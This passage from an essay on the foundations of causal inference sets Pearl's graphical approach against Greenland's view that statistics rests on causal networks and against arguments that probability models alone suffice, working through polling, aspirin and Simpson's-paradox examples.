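How far this goes beyond probability depends on what the probability space includes. Pearl mentions that a 1993 paper treated interventions as additional variables, so that their effects followed by ordinary conditioning, and he describes that treatment as equivalent to the one based on changing equations. The claim that probability is insufficient is thus correct for a distribution of the observed variables under one regime, but it does not rule out expressing causal knowledge in a larger probability model with a variable for the regime. Someone would still have to specify which conditional probabilities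 stay the same from one regime to another, and that is the causal information Pearl says is missing.

Pearl argues that graphs are the best notation for causal assumptions because they make those assumptions easier to judge. In the potential-outcome approach, adjustment is justified by an independence assumption that Pearl considers very hard to judge directly, and most people who try it with five or six variables will probably agree. With a graph, one judges the arrows one at a time and then checks the paths mechanically. Pearl also complains that users of potential outcomes find it hard to tell whether their assumptions are consistent or redundant. Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, goes further, describing the task of judging whether the assumptions are compatible with the data as trivial with graphs and "insurmountable" with potential outcomes. That is too strong,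 because the 2009 survey gives a formal translation between the two notations, so a problem that can be solved with graphs can also be solved with potential outcomes.

The remaining claim is that researchers state their knowledge more accurately and make fewer mistakes when they draw it as a graph. Pearl supports this mostly with worked examples and theorems about what one can read off a graph. Comparing researchers who solve the same problems with graphs and with potential outcomes would give more direct evidence. Ordinary causal graphs also cannot express some assumptions. For example, "The drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it" can be written in potential outcomes as Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every patient, but no arrangement of arrows distinguishes it from its denial. Pearl recommends using the two notations together, with graphs for stating what one knows about causes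 and potential outcomes for questions about individuals.

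## Greenland's case for building statistics on causal networks

Pearl wants statisticians to add a causal notation to the language of probability, whereas Greenland (2021), in *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics*, wants them to start from causes and derive their probability models from those. The chapter appeared in a volume on Pearl's work, and Greenland presents its thesis as a consequence of Pearl's arguments. Greenland's causal network is a causal graph of the whole process that produced a data set. It covers treatments and outcomes, how people entered the study, and why some of their records are missing.

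The argument has three premises:

1. Every data set has a causal history. Somebody designed the study, some people agreed to take part and others refused, and the instruments picked up some things and missed others.
2. Every analysis depends on assumptions about that history. The analyst's network carries them, with arrows that respect the order of events in time and missing arrows that imply independences.
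3. Only knowledge of the history can justify those assumptions.

Greenland concludes that a realistic theory of statistics is part of the theory of causality. Decisions add another causal component, because choosing well requires knowing what each option would cause.

Greenland illustrates the first premise with the search for the Higgs boson. Physicists would announce a discovery only if chance alone had a probability of at most about 0.0000003 of producing such a strong signal. A faulty detector could also produce a strong signal, and no probability threshold guards against that. The physicists guarded against it by painstakingly checking their equipment, and Greenland counts each check as an action that blocks a rival cause of the data.

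Some statisticians who don't share Pearl's enthusiasm for graphs support the second premise. In the review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), Andrew Gelman agrees that even a purely quantitative model involves many assumptions, "causal or otherwise", about how data connect to reality. The phrase "or otherwise" allows for assumptions that aren't causal. For example, many analysts assume that an outcome rises in a straight line with a dose, and Greenland concedes that they rarely deduce this from anything. They assume it because linear models are convenient and stable.

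Most of the disagreement is about the third premise and the step to the conclusion. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that applied statistics needs causal knowledge. To conclude that statistics is a branch of causality theory, Greenland also has to show that probability models can be derived from causal ones.

### Where Greenland departs from Pearl

Greenland and Pearl largely agree about what statisticians should learn. In *Judea Pearl*, a 2018 Amstat News interview that Greenland cites, Pearl blames a "language barrier" for the separation of statistics from causality and complains that causal tools are entering statistical thinking too slowly. They disagree about where statistics ends. Pearl, interviewed by Ian Shrier in 2019, described causal inference as a wedding between "two non-intersecting languages", one for cause and effect and one for data. On this view, the causal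 work is finished once the analyst derives something like the adjustment formula, and the analyst can do the rest with standard statistical methods. Pearl has also called causal information "extra-statistical".

Greenland objects to that word because it gives statisticians an excuse not to learn or teach causal theory. The two disagree partly because they define "statistical" differently. Pearl applies it to whatever can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, while Greenland applies it to the whole practice of collecting data and drawing conclusions from them. Both think causal knowledge goes beyond the joint distribution.

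Pearl and Greenland do differ about estimation. In the drug example, the usual calculation of sampling error treats the 700 patients as independent draws from the population of interest. Greenland would ask how these particular patients came to be in the study, which is a causal question. Pearl's own classification of randomisation as causal supports Greenland's view, because saying that a sample was drawn at random is also a claim about how the data arose.

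Greenland is also less attached than Pearl to one kind of model. In the comments on the blog post *is causality as explicit in fake data simulation as it should be* (2020), Greenland calls structural causal models one of many classes of model in the toolkit and says that whether to teach them depends on the field. Greenland also calls the idea that probability is a sufficient foundation a "massive conceptual error" in applied statistics. Another commenter replies that Donald Rubin never held that idea. The commenter says Rubin first defined the quantity of interest, using unobserved variables where necessary, and treated probability modeling as a convenient tool for estimating it.

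### A survey with uneven response

Greenland's best example is an opinion poll, because the proportion of voters who would vote for a given candidate is a purely descriptive quantity. Let V be a person's voting intention, let S = 1 mean that the person took part in the survey, and let C be a characteristic that affects both. The graph is S ← C → V. Since the pollster sees only people with S = 1, C can distort the result.

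Suppose the pollster invites 10,000 people who match the population exactly. Of these, 40% have C = 1. The candidate has the support of 70% of the people with C = 1, compared with 30% of the rest, so true support is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. But only 20% of the people with C = 1 respond, compared with 60% of the rest.

| | Invited | Took part | Supporters among those who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
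| C = 1 | 4,000 | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| C = 0 | 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,080 (30%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 4,400 | 1,640 (37%) |

The survey puts support at 37%, nine points too low. Inviting more people would not correct this bias, because the same response rates would give the same 37% with a smaller margin of error.

Reweighting repairs the error. The group with C = 1 is 40% of the population but only 18% of the respondents, so each of its members gets a weight of 0.40/0.182 = 2.2. The others get 0.60/0.818 = 0.733. The weighted number of supporters is 560 × 2.2 + 1,080 × 0.733 = 2,024, which is 46% of 4,400. In symbols, the pollster computes

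P(V = 1) = Σ_c P(V = 1 | C = c, S = 1) P(C = c).

This has the same form as the adjustment formula. The population shares P(C = c) have to come from outside the survey, for example from a census.

Greenland also describes reweighting as a causal process, because someone has to get the census figures and program the correction. The graph then gains a weighting variable W, with the arrows C → W → V. Read in the usual way, W → V would mean that reweighting changes how people intend to vote. But reweighting changes only the pollster's estimate, which should have been a separate variable in the graph.

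The formula works only if P(V = 1 | C = c, S = 1) equals P(V = 1 | C = c). Within each group, those who took part must support the candidate at the same rate as those who did not, so V must be independent of S given C. Greenland states this condition and notes that the graph implies it.

The pollster cannot confirm the condition from the survey, because it doesn't show how the non-respondents would vote. Suppose that supporters distrust pollsters, and that in both groups they are half as likely to respond as everyone else. The 560 supporters and 240 others who responded in the first group would then represent 3,294 supporters and 706 others, so true support would be 82% there and 46% in the second group. Overall, 61% of the population would support the candidate, but reweighting the same 4,400 answers would still give an estimate of 46%.

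The condition is also only about probabilities, so a pollster who accepted it for any reason could do the whole calculation without a graph. It is not a causal assumption even by Pearl's standards. Pearl says that associational assumptions can in principle be tested with enough data and fine enough measurement, whereas testing causal ones requires an experiment. The pollster could test this condition without an experiment, by tracking down the non-respondents and asking them.

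### What the arrows add

The pollster can use the arrows to decide whether to believe the condition. Greenland warns that saying only that C is "associated" with participation and voting intention would obscure the reason for concern. It can also lead to the wrong correction.

Imagine a town where half the adults are over 50 and half own their homes, with no connection between the two. Among those over 50, 60% respond to surveys, compared with 20% of younger adults. Among homeowners, 70% support a candidate, compared with 30% of other adults. Age has no effect on support, and owning a home has no effect on response, so an unweighted survey correctly finds 50% support. The town newsletter goes to every adult who is over 50 or owns a home. Its readers are 75% of the adults but 87.5% of the respondents, and reading it is associated with both responding and supporting the candidate. A pollster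 who noticed this and reweighted by readership would get 47%.

Newsletter readership (C) is a collider between age and home ownership, and conditioning on it connects participation (S) to voting intention (V). Knowing what causes readership distinguishes this case from the first survey, but the associations of C with S and V alone do not. The difference can also be written in probabilities, since V is independent of S in the town but not independent of S given C. Few people could judge that statement directly, but anyone who knows how the newsletter is distributed can draw the arrows.

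The arrows also allow predictions about the effects of changing the survey. In the graph S ← C → V, paying more people to take part would change the sample but not their votes. If being interviewed got people thinking about the candidate, the graph would need an arrow from S to V, and the payment would change votes too. Data from a single survey could fit either graph. *On the Use of Generative Models in Observational Causal Analysis* (2023) adds that causal analysis requires at least a partial order in which the values arose, and that a generative model's single joint distribution does not supply one. Greenland therefore defines the "data generator" as the actual physical mechanisms behind the observations.

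A commenter on the blog post about simulated data says that generating artificial data in causal order, from early causes to final effects, may limit researchers to a much narrower class of distributions than all possible joint distributions. But the order alone excludes nothing, because the product rule factorises any joint distribution in any order. The class narrows when researchers assume that some effects are absent or restrict the form of those that remain.

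Selection can also mislead researchers who have randomised the treatment. In Greenland's graph for this case, S ← C → Y ← X, the characteristic C affects both who joins a trial and how well the treatment X works. Suppose that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points when C = 1 and by 10 points when C = 0, and that people join at the same rates as in the survey. The average effect in the population is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 points, but the trial will find an effect of about 14 points. The results differ because the participants are a different mix of people from the population, not because of confounding or collider bias.

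### How much an independence assumption asserts

Greenland supports the third premise with a calculation. Statisticians routinely assume that N observations are independent and identically distributed, and this one assumption puts many constraints on the joint distribution. Greenland counts the constraints for exchangeability, a weaker assumption, which requires the joint distribution to stay the same however the observations are reordered. There are N! ways to order N observations. Excluding the original order, Greenland arrives at N! − 1 independent constraints, or 3,628,799 for ten observations.

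This number is wrong, because Greenland defines constraints as independent only if none can be deduced from the others. Suppose the distribution stays the same when the first two observations are swapped, and also when every observation moves one place along and the last goes to the front. Then it stays the same under any sequence of these two moves, and such sequences can produce every possible ordering. Two of the constraints therefore imply all the rest, however large N is.

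The number of constraints, two, is a poor measure of the assumption's strength because each constraint equates many probabilities. Counting free parameters is better. An unrestricted joint distribution for N yes-or-no observations has 2ᴺ − 1 free parameters. Under exchangeability, all sequences with the same number of yeses have the same probability. As *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) explains, the distribution then depends only on N + 1 numbers, one for each possible number of yeses. Only N of these numbers are free, because the total probability must be one. *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021) gets the same answer geometrically, by showing that these distributions form an N-dimensional simplex, the general version of a triangle.

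Exchangeability therefore imposes

(2ᴺ − 1) − N = 2ᴺ − 1 − N

constraints. For three observations there are four. The three sequences with one yes must be equally probable, which takes two equations, and so must the three sequences with two yeses. For ten observations there are 1,023 − 10 = 1,013.

The corrected count still supports Greenland's claim that the assumption contains more information than the data could supply. Ten observations cannot establish that 1,013 constraints hold, and collecting more makes the shortfall worse, because each new observation roughly doubles the number of constraints. Greenland points out that the constraints still outnumber the observations under the much stronger assumption that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. Exchangeability then requires equal means, equal variances and equal covariances, which makes 62 constraints for ten observations.

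Data can still expose particular failures. If 500 yeses were followed by 500 noes, nobody would keep believing the order was irrelevant. But each check tests for one kind of pattern, and passing it leaves most of the constraints untested.

The count also doesn't imply that the missing information must be causal. Someone who knows nothing about the order of ten answers may judge them exchangeable for that reason, and that one judgment entails all 1,013 equations. Greenland calls this a subjective assumption and says that justifying it would require detailed knowledge that no factor influenced both selection and outcomes. A Bayesian who uses probability to express personal uncertainty can reply that the judgment accurately reports that uncertainty and needs no further justification. Counting parameters can't settle this disagreement, which is about what a probability model is supposed to describe.

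### Deriving probability from a physical mechanism

Greenland thinks a probability model should describe the physical process that generated the data. In Greenland's example, a person tosses a coin against a wall and steps back before it lands, so that even a skilled tosser can't control the result. Even if the laws of motion are deterministic, the outcome depends on the throw in too complicated a way for anyone to predict a single toss, so predictions have to rely on the regular behavior of many tosses. No toss influences another, and Greenland says this physical independence is what entitles teachers to tell students that betting systems will fail. In the causal graph, there are no arrows between tosses. If the coin's bias is unknown, a single node for it points to every toss, so earlier results help predict later ones without influencing them.

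Greenland uses this idea to redefine "objective" statistics. He calls a distribution objective if it can be derived from a verifiable physical mechanism and the analyst has reason, from direct observation, to think the mechanism stays the same from trial to trial. This standard applies equally to frequentists and Bayesians. It allows Bayesian methods but rejects priors that merely express opinions. Greenland also hopes that requiring physical justification will limit the false certainty that comes from choosing a model and then treating it as a known fact.

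Greenland acknowledges that few models in medicine and social science would meet this standard. In an observational study, the usual confidence interval assumes randomisation that never happened. Greenland would treat it as a blur around the estimate that reflects irreducible uncertainty about the process that generated the data. An interval for the treatment's effect would also have to allow for confounding, selection and other sources of bias, which would require a causal model.

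The coin example still leaves probability in the foundations. Suppose the result switches between heads and tails with each increase of a hundredth of a meter per second in the speed of the throw. If a person's throws vary smoothly over a range of one meter per second, about half will land heads, and the exact distribution of speeds will hardly matter. But a machine that repeated its speed to within a thousandth of a meter per second could produce heads every time. The mechanism gives a probability of one half only when combined with an assumption about the probability distribution of speeds.

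The same gap appears in inferring probabilistic independence from physical independence. Greenland says that only physically blocking all causal effects on selection or treatment can justify the whole set of independence constraints deductively. But even the theorem that yields the causal Markov condition assumes that the unobserved terms are probabilistically independent. An experimenter who uses a random-number generator has excellent reasons to accept that assumption, but it is still an assumption about probability. The coin and the random-number generator show that physical knowledge can make a probability model credible, which is weaker than deriving probability from causality.

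### A wrong causal theory that predicted well

If statistics is to rest on causal networks, it matters how anyone can know that a network is right. Greenland's own example should make people cautious. The word "malaria" comes from the Italian for "bad air". People noticed that the disease was more common near swamps and blamed the foul-smelling air. Their theory was

swamp → toxic air → malaria,

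and they thought that the location of a house mattered for the same reason. They drained swamps and built raised houses, and malaria declined. The true intermediate cause was exposure to mosquitoes, but the two theories predicted the same results for both measures.

The interventions had tested whether swamps and housing affect malaria, but not how. Both theories imply that P(malaria | do(drain the swamp)) is lower than the rate with the swamp left alone. They differ on what happens when we intervene on the intermediate cause. For example, a net over the bed keeps out mosquitoes but lets the air through, so it should help if mosquitoes cause malaria and do nothing if bad air does.

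Greenland concludes that an experiment provides evidence about the whole class of mechanisms that have a directed path from the intervention to the outcome. A result that fits one detailed mechanism is no reason to accept that mechanism as true, and people should test a pathway before acting on it. Causal theories claim more than associations do and so are more likely to be wrong, but Greenland does not see this as a disadvantage, because the extra claims give researchers more to test.

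The example is also a reason not to demand too much realism. The people who drained the swamps were right that this would reduce malaria, and a graph with the single arrow swamp → malaria would have been enough to predict it. An analyst who insisted on describing the whole physical mechanism would have added a false claim that the prediction didn't need. Greenland's demand for realistic causal models is therefore best applied to the arrows that a particular conclusion depends on. In the survey, these arrows concern what affects participation and voting intention, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the candidate's speeches influence voters.

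### How much counts as causal

Greenland applies the word "causal" very widely. Greenland starts the chapter with a dictionary definition of statistics as a branch of mathematics and amends it to "the science of data collection, organization, analysis, interpretation and presentation". According to Greenland, this definition is implicitly causal throughout, because each activity can affect the next. Greenland also calls a flow chart of a statistical calculation a causal diagram, since each step determines the one after it. A commenter on the blog post complains that "causality" already means different things in different disciplines. A critic might suspect that Greenland proves the thesis by calling any sequence of events causal.

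Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, gives a stricter test, by which Y is a cause of Z if we can change Z by manipulating Y. Mere sequence is not enough, since a rooster crows before sunrise but keeping it quiet would not delay the dawn. Most of Greenland's examples pass this test. If the pollster invites different people, the sample changes, and if someone alters a weight, the estimate changes.

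Ethnicity, the characteristic C in Greenland's original version of the survey, is a harder case. Greenland says being a white male causes sympathy for Donald Trump's pronouncements. Applying Pearl's test requires saying what it would mean to change a person's ethnicity from outside. The pollster can ignore this problem, because reweighting also works if ethnicity is only a marker for income or neighborhood, as long as V is independent of S given C.

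Pearl's lecture also poses a problem for Greenland's definition of the data generator as the entire set of mechanisms behind the observations. Pearl argues that the direction of causation depends on how a scientist separates a system from its surroundings, and that causation would disappear from a model of the whole universe because nobody would be outside it to intervene. Any usable network therefore has to leave things out, and the analyst has to decide what to exclude.

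A subject can also pass Pearl's test without being part of causality theory. When a bookkeeper changes an entry in a ledger, the total changes, yet arithmetic is not a branch of causality theory. The calculation that turned 37% into 46% was also arithmetic. Whether 46% is right does not depend on a computer having carried out the calculation in a series of causal steps. The flow chart is therefore weak evidence for Greenland's thesis.

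Greenland's remarks about publication are more persuasive. Researchers often report "no association" when a p-value exceeds 0.05, and the result can strongly affect whether and where a study is published. Someone who averages the published studies is therefore working from a selected sample, as the pollster was. But here the result itself influences selection, as in the example of supporters who distrusted pollsters, so reweighting by study characteristics will not generally remove the bias.

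## The reply that probability is enough

Pearl and Greenland both point to causal knowledge that the observational distribution leaves out. One reply is that a larger distribution can include it. An analyst who wants to know what would happen under an intervention can add variables for the intervened setting, write down one joint distribution over the observed and intervened settings, and do the rest by ordinary conditioning. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) develop this reply in detail in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. They take their method from a maxim in David MacKay's textbook, "Always write down the probability of everything", which they read as including hypothetical settings.

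### The aspirin model

Their main example is about headaches. Z is the severity of a person's headache at the start, X is the dose of aspirin the person chooses, and Y is how long the headache lasts. The model is

X = Zᵃ ε_X,  Y = (Zᵇ / Xᶜ) ε_Y,

where Z and the two random terms are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions. People with worse headaches take more aspirin (a > 0) and suffer for longer (b > 0), while c measures how strongly aspirin shortens a headache.

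With the values Mlodozeniec and colleagues use for one of their plots, including c = 1, doubling the dose halves a headache's duration at any given severity. But in a survey, people who took twice the dose would have headaches lasting about 55% longer on average, because their headaches were worse to begin with.

To find the effect of the dose, one adds a second set of variables, Z\*, X\* and Y\*, for a world in which somebody assigns the dose. The axioms of probability don't connect this world to the first one. Three assumptions do, with P\* standing for the distribution of the starred variables:

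1. P\*(Z) = P(Z). Assigning doses does not change how severe headaches are at the start.
2. P\*(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X, Z). A given dose works the same way whoever chose it.
3. X\* equals the assigned dose x\*, whatever the severity.

The two worlds share the unknown parameters, written together as θ, so survey data from the first world are informative about the second. The joint distribution is

P(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ | θ) P(xᵢ | zᵢ, θ) P(yᵢ | xᵢ, zᵢ, θ) × P(z\* | θ) P(y\* | x\*, z\*, θ).

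The first factor is the prior, the product over i covers the people in the survey, and the last two factors describe the world with assigned doses. Conditioning on the survey gives a posterior for θ and therefore a distribution for Y\*. If the parameters are known, the average of Y\* is a constant times (x\*)⁻ᶜ, so with c = 1, doubling the assigned dose halves the average headache. The calculation doesn't use the do-operator, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat as a convenient shorthand for getting from the first distribution to the second.

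In this two-world model, a graph only records which variables are independent, so one may reverse an arrow if the independences stay the same. With the do-operator, the direction of the arrows matters because it determines which factor to delete. Six acyclic graphs join severity, dose and duration with an arrow between every pair. All six fit any observational distribution, but they do not all imply the same result when someone sets the dose. The two-world model expresses the information in a causal graph's arrowheads through the equalities between P\* and P.

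### The table of 1,000 people again

The same method works on the earlier table, in which the treated recovered more often at each value of Z but less often overall. Assume first that P\*(Z) = P(Z) and P\*(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X, Z). This leads back to the adjustment formula, which gave recovery rates of 0.70 with the treatment and 0.60 without it under the common-cause graph, so the effect is +0.10. Now keep the second equality but replace the first with P\*(Z | X) = P(Z | X). In the table, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated have Z = 1, so

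P\*(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58,

P\*(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72,

and the effect is −0.14, as it was under the complication graph.

Either P\*(Z) = P(Z) or P\*(Z | X) = P(Z | X) could express the assumption that everything else stays the same, but here they contradict each other. If everyone receives the treatment, 50% of people will have Z = 1 under the first equality and 80% under the second. Because Z and X are dependent in the data, any intervention on X must violate one of the two equalities, and the axioms do not determine which. Without assuming any equalities, the table would be compatible with every effect from −1 to +1.

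### Probability, or causation under another name

One can defend the equalities as ordinary probability. Each one equates two probabilities, and statisticians often assume that a conditional probability is the same in two settings, for example when they apply one city's response rates to a survey in another. Given data from both settings, they can test such an equality with standard methods. Pearl's example "mud does not cause rain" becomes P\*(rain) = P(rain), where the star marks days on which somebody has hosed down the path. The analyst has to specify that the star means an intervention, just as the analyst has to specify that X means aspirin, because the axioms of probability don't define what symbols refer to in the world.

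A defender of Pearl can answer that the star is the do-operator in another notation. P\*(Y | X = x) is the same quantity as P(Y | do(X = x)), and explaining what Y\* means requires describing an intervention. The reasons for accepting the equalities are usually causal too. We accept P\*(Z) = P(Z) when Z is the severity of an illness before treatment, because treatment cannot change how ill someone was beforehand, but we reject it when Z is a complication that the treatment causes. An analyst who has no data collected under the intervention must rely on reasons like these.

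Probability can express the equalities and work out their consequences, as the defense says, but Pearl's defender is right that it gives no reason to believe them. The do-calculus also gets its causal content from outside probability. According to *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022), all of its rules follow from the ordinary probability calculus and a single "intervention principle", which states how a causal graph's distribution changes when someone intervenes.

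Ferreira (2019) argues in *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* that standard probability theory can represent an intervention without new notation, but that assumptions about probability distributions are not enough to specify a causal model. In the mathematical theory, a random variable is a function, so a patient's response can be defined as R = f(X, B, ε), where X is the treatment, B the background conditions and ε an error. Replacing X with a fixed value x gives another random variable for the same patient, f(x, B, ε). To specify a causal model, the modeler has to define the variables from one another in an order that follows the supposed causes and effects. Those definitions rest on postulates about the real problem that the modeler cannot check before using the model.

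### Lindley and Novick on exchangeability

Long before anyone proposed the aspirin model, Bayesians tried to settle such cases without mentioning causes. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981; technical report 1979) describe inference as using data on some units to draw a conclusion about one further unit. The statistician has to judge which of the earlier units are exchangeable with the new one.

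In their medical example, 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. The treated recover more often overall (50% against 40%) but less often among men (60% against 70%) and among women (20% against 30%). A new patient arrives, and the doctor does not know the patient's sex. Lindley and Novick judge this patient exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, so the chance of recovery with the treatment is

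0.6 × p(male | treated) + 0.2 × p(female | treated).

Lindley and Novick judge that the decision to treat the new patient does not depend on the patient's sex, which nobody knows. They therefore use the share of men among all 80 patients, one half, and get a 0.40 chance of recovery with the treatment. Without it the chance is 0.50, so the patient is better off untreated. Using the share of men among the patients treated earlier, three quarters, would have given a 0.50 chance with the treatment.

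Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to a different example. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. They now judge a new plant exchangeable with earlier plants of the same variety in yield and height jointly. The chance of a high yield is then 0.50 for the white variety and 0.40 for the black, so a farmer should plant the white one. In starred notation, they assume P\*(Z) = P(Z) for the patients and P\*(Z | X) = P(Z | X) for the plants. They considered using the language of causation but decided against it because the concept "does not seem to be well-defined". They hoped that exchangeability would help to formalize causation.

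In *Simpson's Paradox: An Anatomy*, Pearl replies that the talk of exchangeability only decorates an informal causal argument. He supposes that the earlier patients chose their own treatment, whereas a doctor will choose for the new one. To judge the new patient exchangeable with them, one must already have a causal view about whether that change matters.

Pearl also accuses Lindley and Novick of writing P(F | C), the probability of being female given the treatment, where they needed P(F | do(C)). This is unfair, because Lindley and Novick use a capital P for frequencies in the data and a small p, which serves the same purpose as a star, for the new patient. They also point out that the two differ here.

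Pearl's criticism of Lindley and Novick's reasoning is stronger. They say that the decision to treat does not depend on the patient's unknown sex. But if the third variable is blood pressure, which the treatment alters, the decision doesn't depend on its unknown value either, and yet treating the two as independent would give the wrong answer. The relevant difference is that a drug can change blood pressure but not sex. Lindley and Novick rely on this difference themselves. They call a plant's height a result of its variety, and they advise considering only factors that exist before the treatments are allocated and ignoring those that the allocation influences. This advice is causal. It is also too simple, because a variable that exists before treatment can be a collider.

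### Lindley's reply to Pearl

In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) describes statistics as the study of uncertainty and cites many demonstrations that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability. This gave Lindley a general reason to think that probability must be enough, since uncertainty about what a treatment would do is still uncertainty and must follow the same rules.

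In the same year, Lindley sent Pearl's blog a letter titled *On causality and decision trees*. Decision trees are diagrams of a person's options and their possible results. Lindley accepts that Pearl's rule for interventions makes sense where its assumption applies, but cannot see its relevance to decision trees. For them, Lindley says, "Nothing more than the joint distributions (and utility considerations) are needed."

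A decision tree needs only a probability of recovery for each option, but it has to be the probability of recovery if that option is chosen. If Z in the table of 1,000 people is severity before treatment, that probability is 0.70 for treatment, while the recovery rate among people who happened to be treated is 0.58. Someone who enters 0.70 in the tree has used the equality P\*(Z) = P(Z), even if they didn't write it down.

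Lindley titled his 2002 review of Pearl's book *Causality* "Seeing and doing", a distinction Pearl himself makes. Ferreira cites the review as a sign that other researchers had partly accepted Pearl's view of the limits of statistical language, or had similar misconceptions. He regrets this because he thinks the traditional language was always adequate.

### Bayes' rule in place of the do-calculus

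Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, give a general recipe for building the two-world model:

1. Draw the causal graph for the observed cases.
2. Give each variable a parameter that governs how it depends on its parents.
3. Draw the graph again for a new case, with the treatment fixed and the arrows into it removed.
4. Let the two graphs share every parameter except the treatment's.

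Bayes' rule then gives a prediction for the new case. Lattimore and Rohde test the recipe on invented data for 850 people that show Simpson's paradox. They compare its predictions with estimates from the formulas that the do-calculus yields:

| Role of the third variable | Method | Recovery under treatment 0 | Recovery under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | do-calculus | 0.438 | 0.636 |
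| Common cause | Bayes' rule | 0.439 | 0.630 |
| Between treatment and recovery | do-calculus | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| Between treatment and recovery | Bayes' rule | 0.555 | 0.539 |

The small differences come from the flat priors, which have the same effect as adding one to each count. These differences shrink as the data grow. The recipe replaces the do-calculus, but the analyst still has to supply the causal graph at the first step.

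The two methods differ more when the data do not identify the effect, for example because a hidden variable affects both treatment and recovery. The do-calculus then gives no formula for the effect, whereas the Bayesian calculation still gives a posterior. Lattimore and Rohde show that the data determine the parameters of the observational distribution, but the effect depends on a second set of parameters. Observing more people never changes the prior that links the two sets.

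The data can still narrow the range of possible effects, even if we ignore Z in the table of 1,000 people and allow for any hidden common cause. The 290 people who took the treatment and recovered would also have recovered if someone had given it to them, provided that being given it is no different from choosing it. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated people might have recovered with the treatment. So if everyone were treated, between 290 and 790 would recover. By the same reasoning, between 360 and 860 would recover if nobody were treated. The effect therefore lies between −0.57 and +0.43, and where the posterior settles within this range depends on the prior.

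The front-door problem is harder for the Bayesian method. Applied directly, the recipe includes the hidden genotype, which leaves a large posterior over parameters that the data cannot identify. Lattimore and Rohde avoid this by rewriting the model in terms of quantities that the data do identify, and so recover Pearl's formula. They describe the crucial expression as purely probabilistic but distinctly "Pearlian". They admit that they have no systematic way of finding such rewritings, whereas an algorithm based on the do-calculus finds a formula whenever one exists. In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), they say that the advantage of their approach is mostly conceptual and that the joint model is more cumbersome to compute with.

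### Probabilities over causal models

A Bayesian can also treat each causal model as a hypothesis, give it a prior probability, and average the models' predictions. For the table of 1,000 people, giving the common-cause and complication graphs equal probability produced an expected effect of −0.02.

Such an average is useful for making decisions, and here the best choice is not to treat. Suppose a clerk can find out which of the two graphs is right by looking up whether Z was recorded before or after the treatment. The effect is equally likely to be +0.10, in which case everyone should be treated, or −0.14, in which case nobody should be. Looking it up therefore gains 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 on average, or five extra recoveries per 100 patients. Pearl has no reason to object to this calculation, because it uses probability to express uncertainty about which causal model is true, and the models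 still contain causal claims.

Some subjectivists go further and reject causality altogether. Greenland mentions Frank Lad as one of them. To decide whether to take a drug, a person with this view can hold a probability of recovery for each choice without giving a causal reason. The rules of probability allow this, but they also allow another person who has seen the same table to hold the opposite probabilities, and neither could use causal reasoning to persuade the other.

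### Counterfactuals by the same method

Mlodozeniec and colleagues handle counterfactuals by letting the actual and counterfactual worlds share facts about an individual as well as parameters. If a friend took aspirin for a headache that still lasted for hours, you might wonder whether a larger dose would have ended it sooner. The headache's severity is a single variable shared by both worlds. The dose your friend took and how long the headache lasted are evidence about its severity, which then helps predict how long it would have lasted with the larger dose.

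The analyst also has to decide whether the worlds share the random term ε_Y. Suppose a headache as severe as your friend's typically lasts eight hours with half a tablet and two hours with two tablets. Your friend took half a tablet, and the headache lasted ten hours. If ε_Y represents a lasting trait of your friend, such as body weight, it carries over, and with two tablets the headache would have lasted 10/8 × 2 = 2.5 hours. If it represents variation in how much aspirin a tablet contains, there is no reason to carry it over, and the best guess remains about two hours.

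Even when the worlds share the term, the answer depends on how it enters the equation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second version of the model, in which a factor that lengthens headaches at doses above one unit shortens them in the same proportion at doses below it. If the unit is one tablet, this version implies that your friend's headache would have lasted 8/10 × 2 = 1.6 hours. No survey or randomized trial could distinguish the two versions, because the factor and its reciprocal have the same distribution.

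Pearl's definition of a counterfactual carries every random term over from the actual world to the hypothetical one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider this too restrictive and conclude that structural causal models are sufficient but not necessary for counterfactuals. The definition is less restrictive than it looks, because a structural model can give each dose its own independent random term, which has the same effect as not carrying one over. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that Pearl and Alexander Balke proposed a very similar "twin network" in 1994.

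### The dispute about the word "statistical"

Pearl has said that insisting on the distinction between causal and statistical concepts would be enough to make his work worthwhile. Mlodozeniec and colleagues believe the disagreement is mainly about words. If "statistical" means "concerning the observational distribution", then by definition statistics cannot answer causal questions. They find this definition historically inaccurate because statisticians have long studied what happens when distributions change. They prefer Pearl's later contrast between associational and causal concepts, though they object that it labels too much as causal. Nobody in this exchange thinks that data from one regime are enough without further assumptions. Gelman, in his review of *The Book of Why*, calls the big picture important whatever notation one uses.

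Pearl warns in reply that causal assumptions can hide in the choice of a joint distribution, and the aspirin model shows how this can happen. Suppose Z is the level of prostaglandins, the substances through which aspirin mainly works, measured after people take the tablet. An analyst who copies the earlier equalities would assume P\*(Z) = P(Z) and so remove most of aspirin's effect from the model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also warn against this mistake. They say that writing out the joint model makes its assumptions "crystal clear", but an analyst can state an assumption clearly and still not notice that it is false. To draw a causal graph, the analyst would at least have to decide whether the arrow runs from the aspirin to the prostaglandins or the other way.

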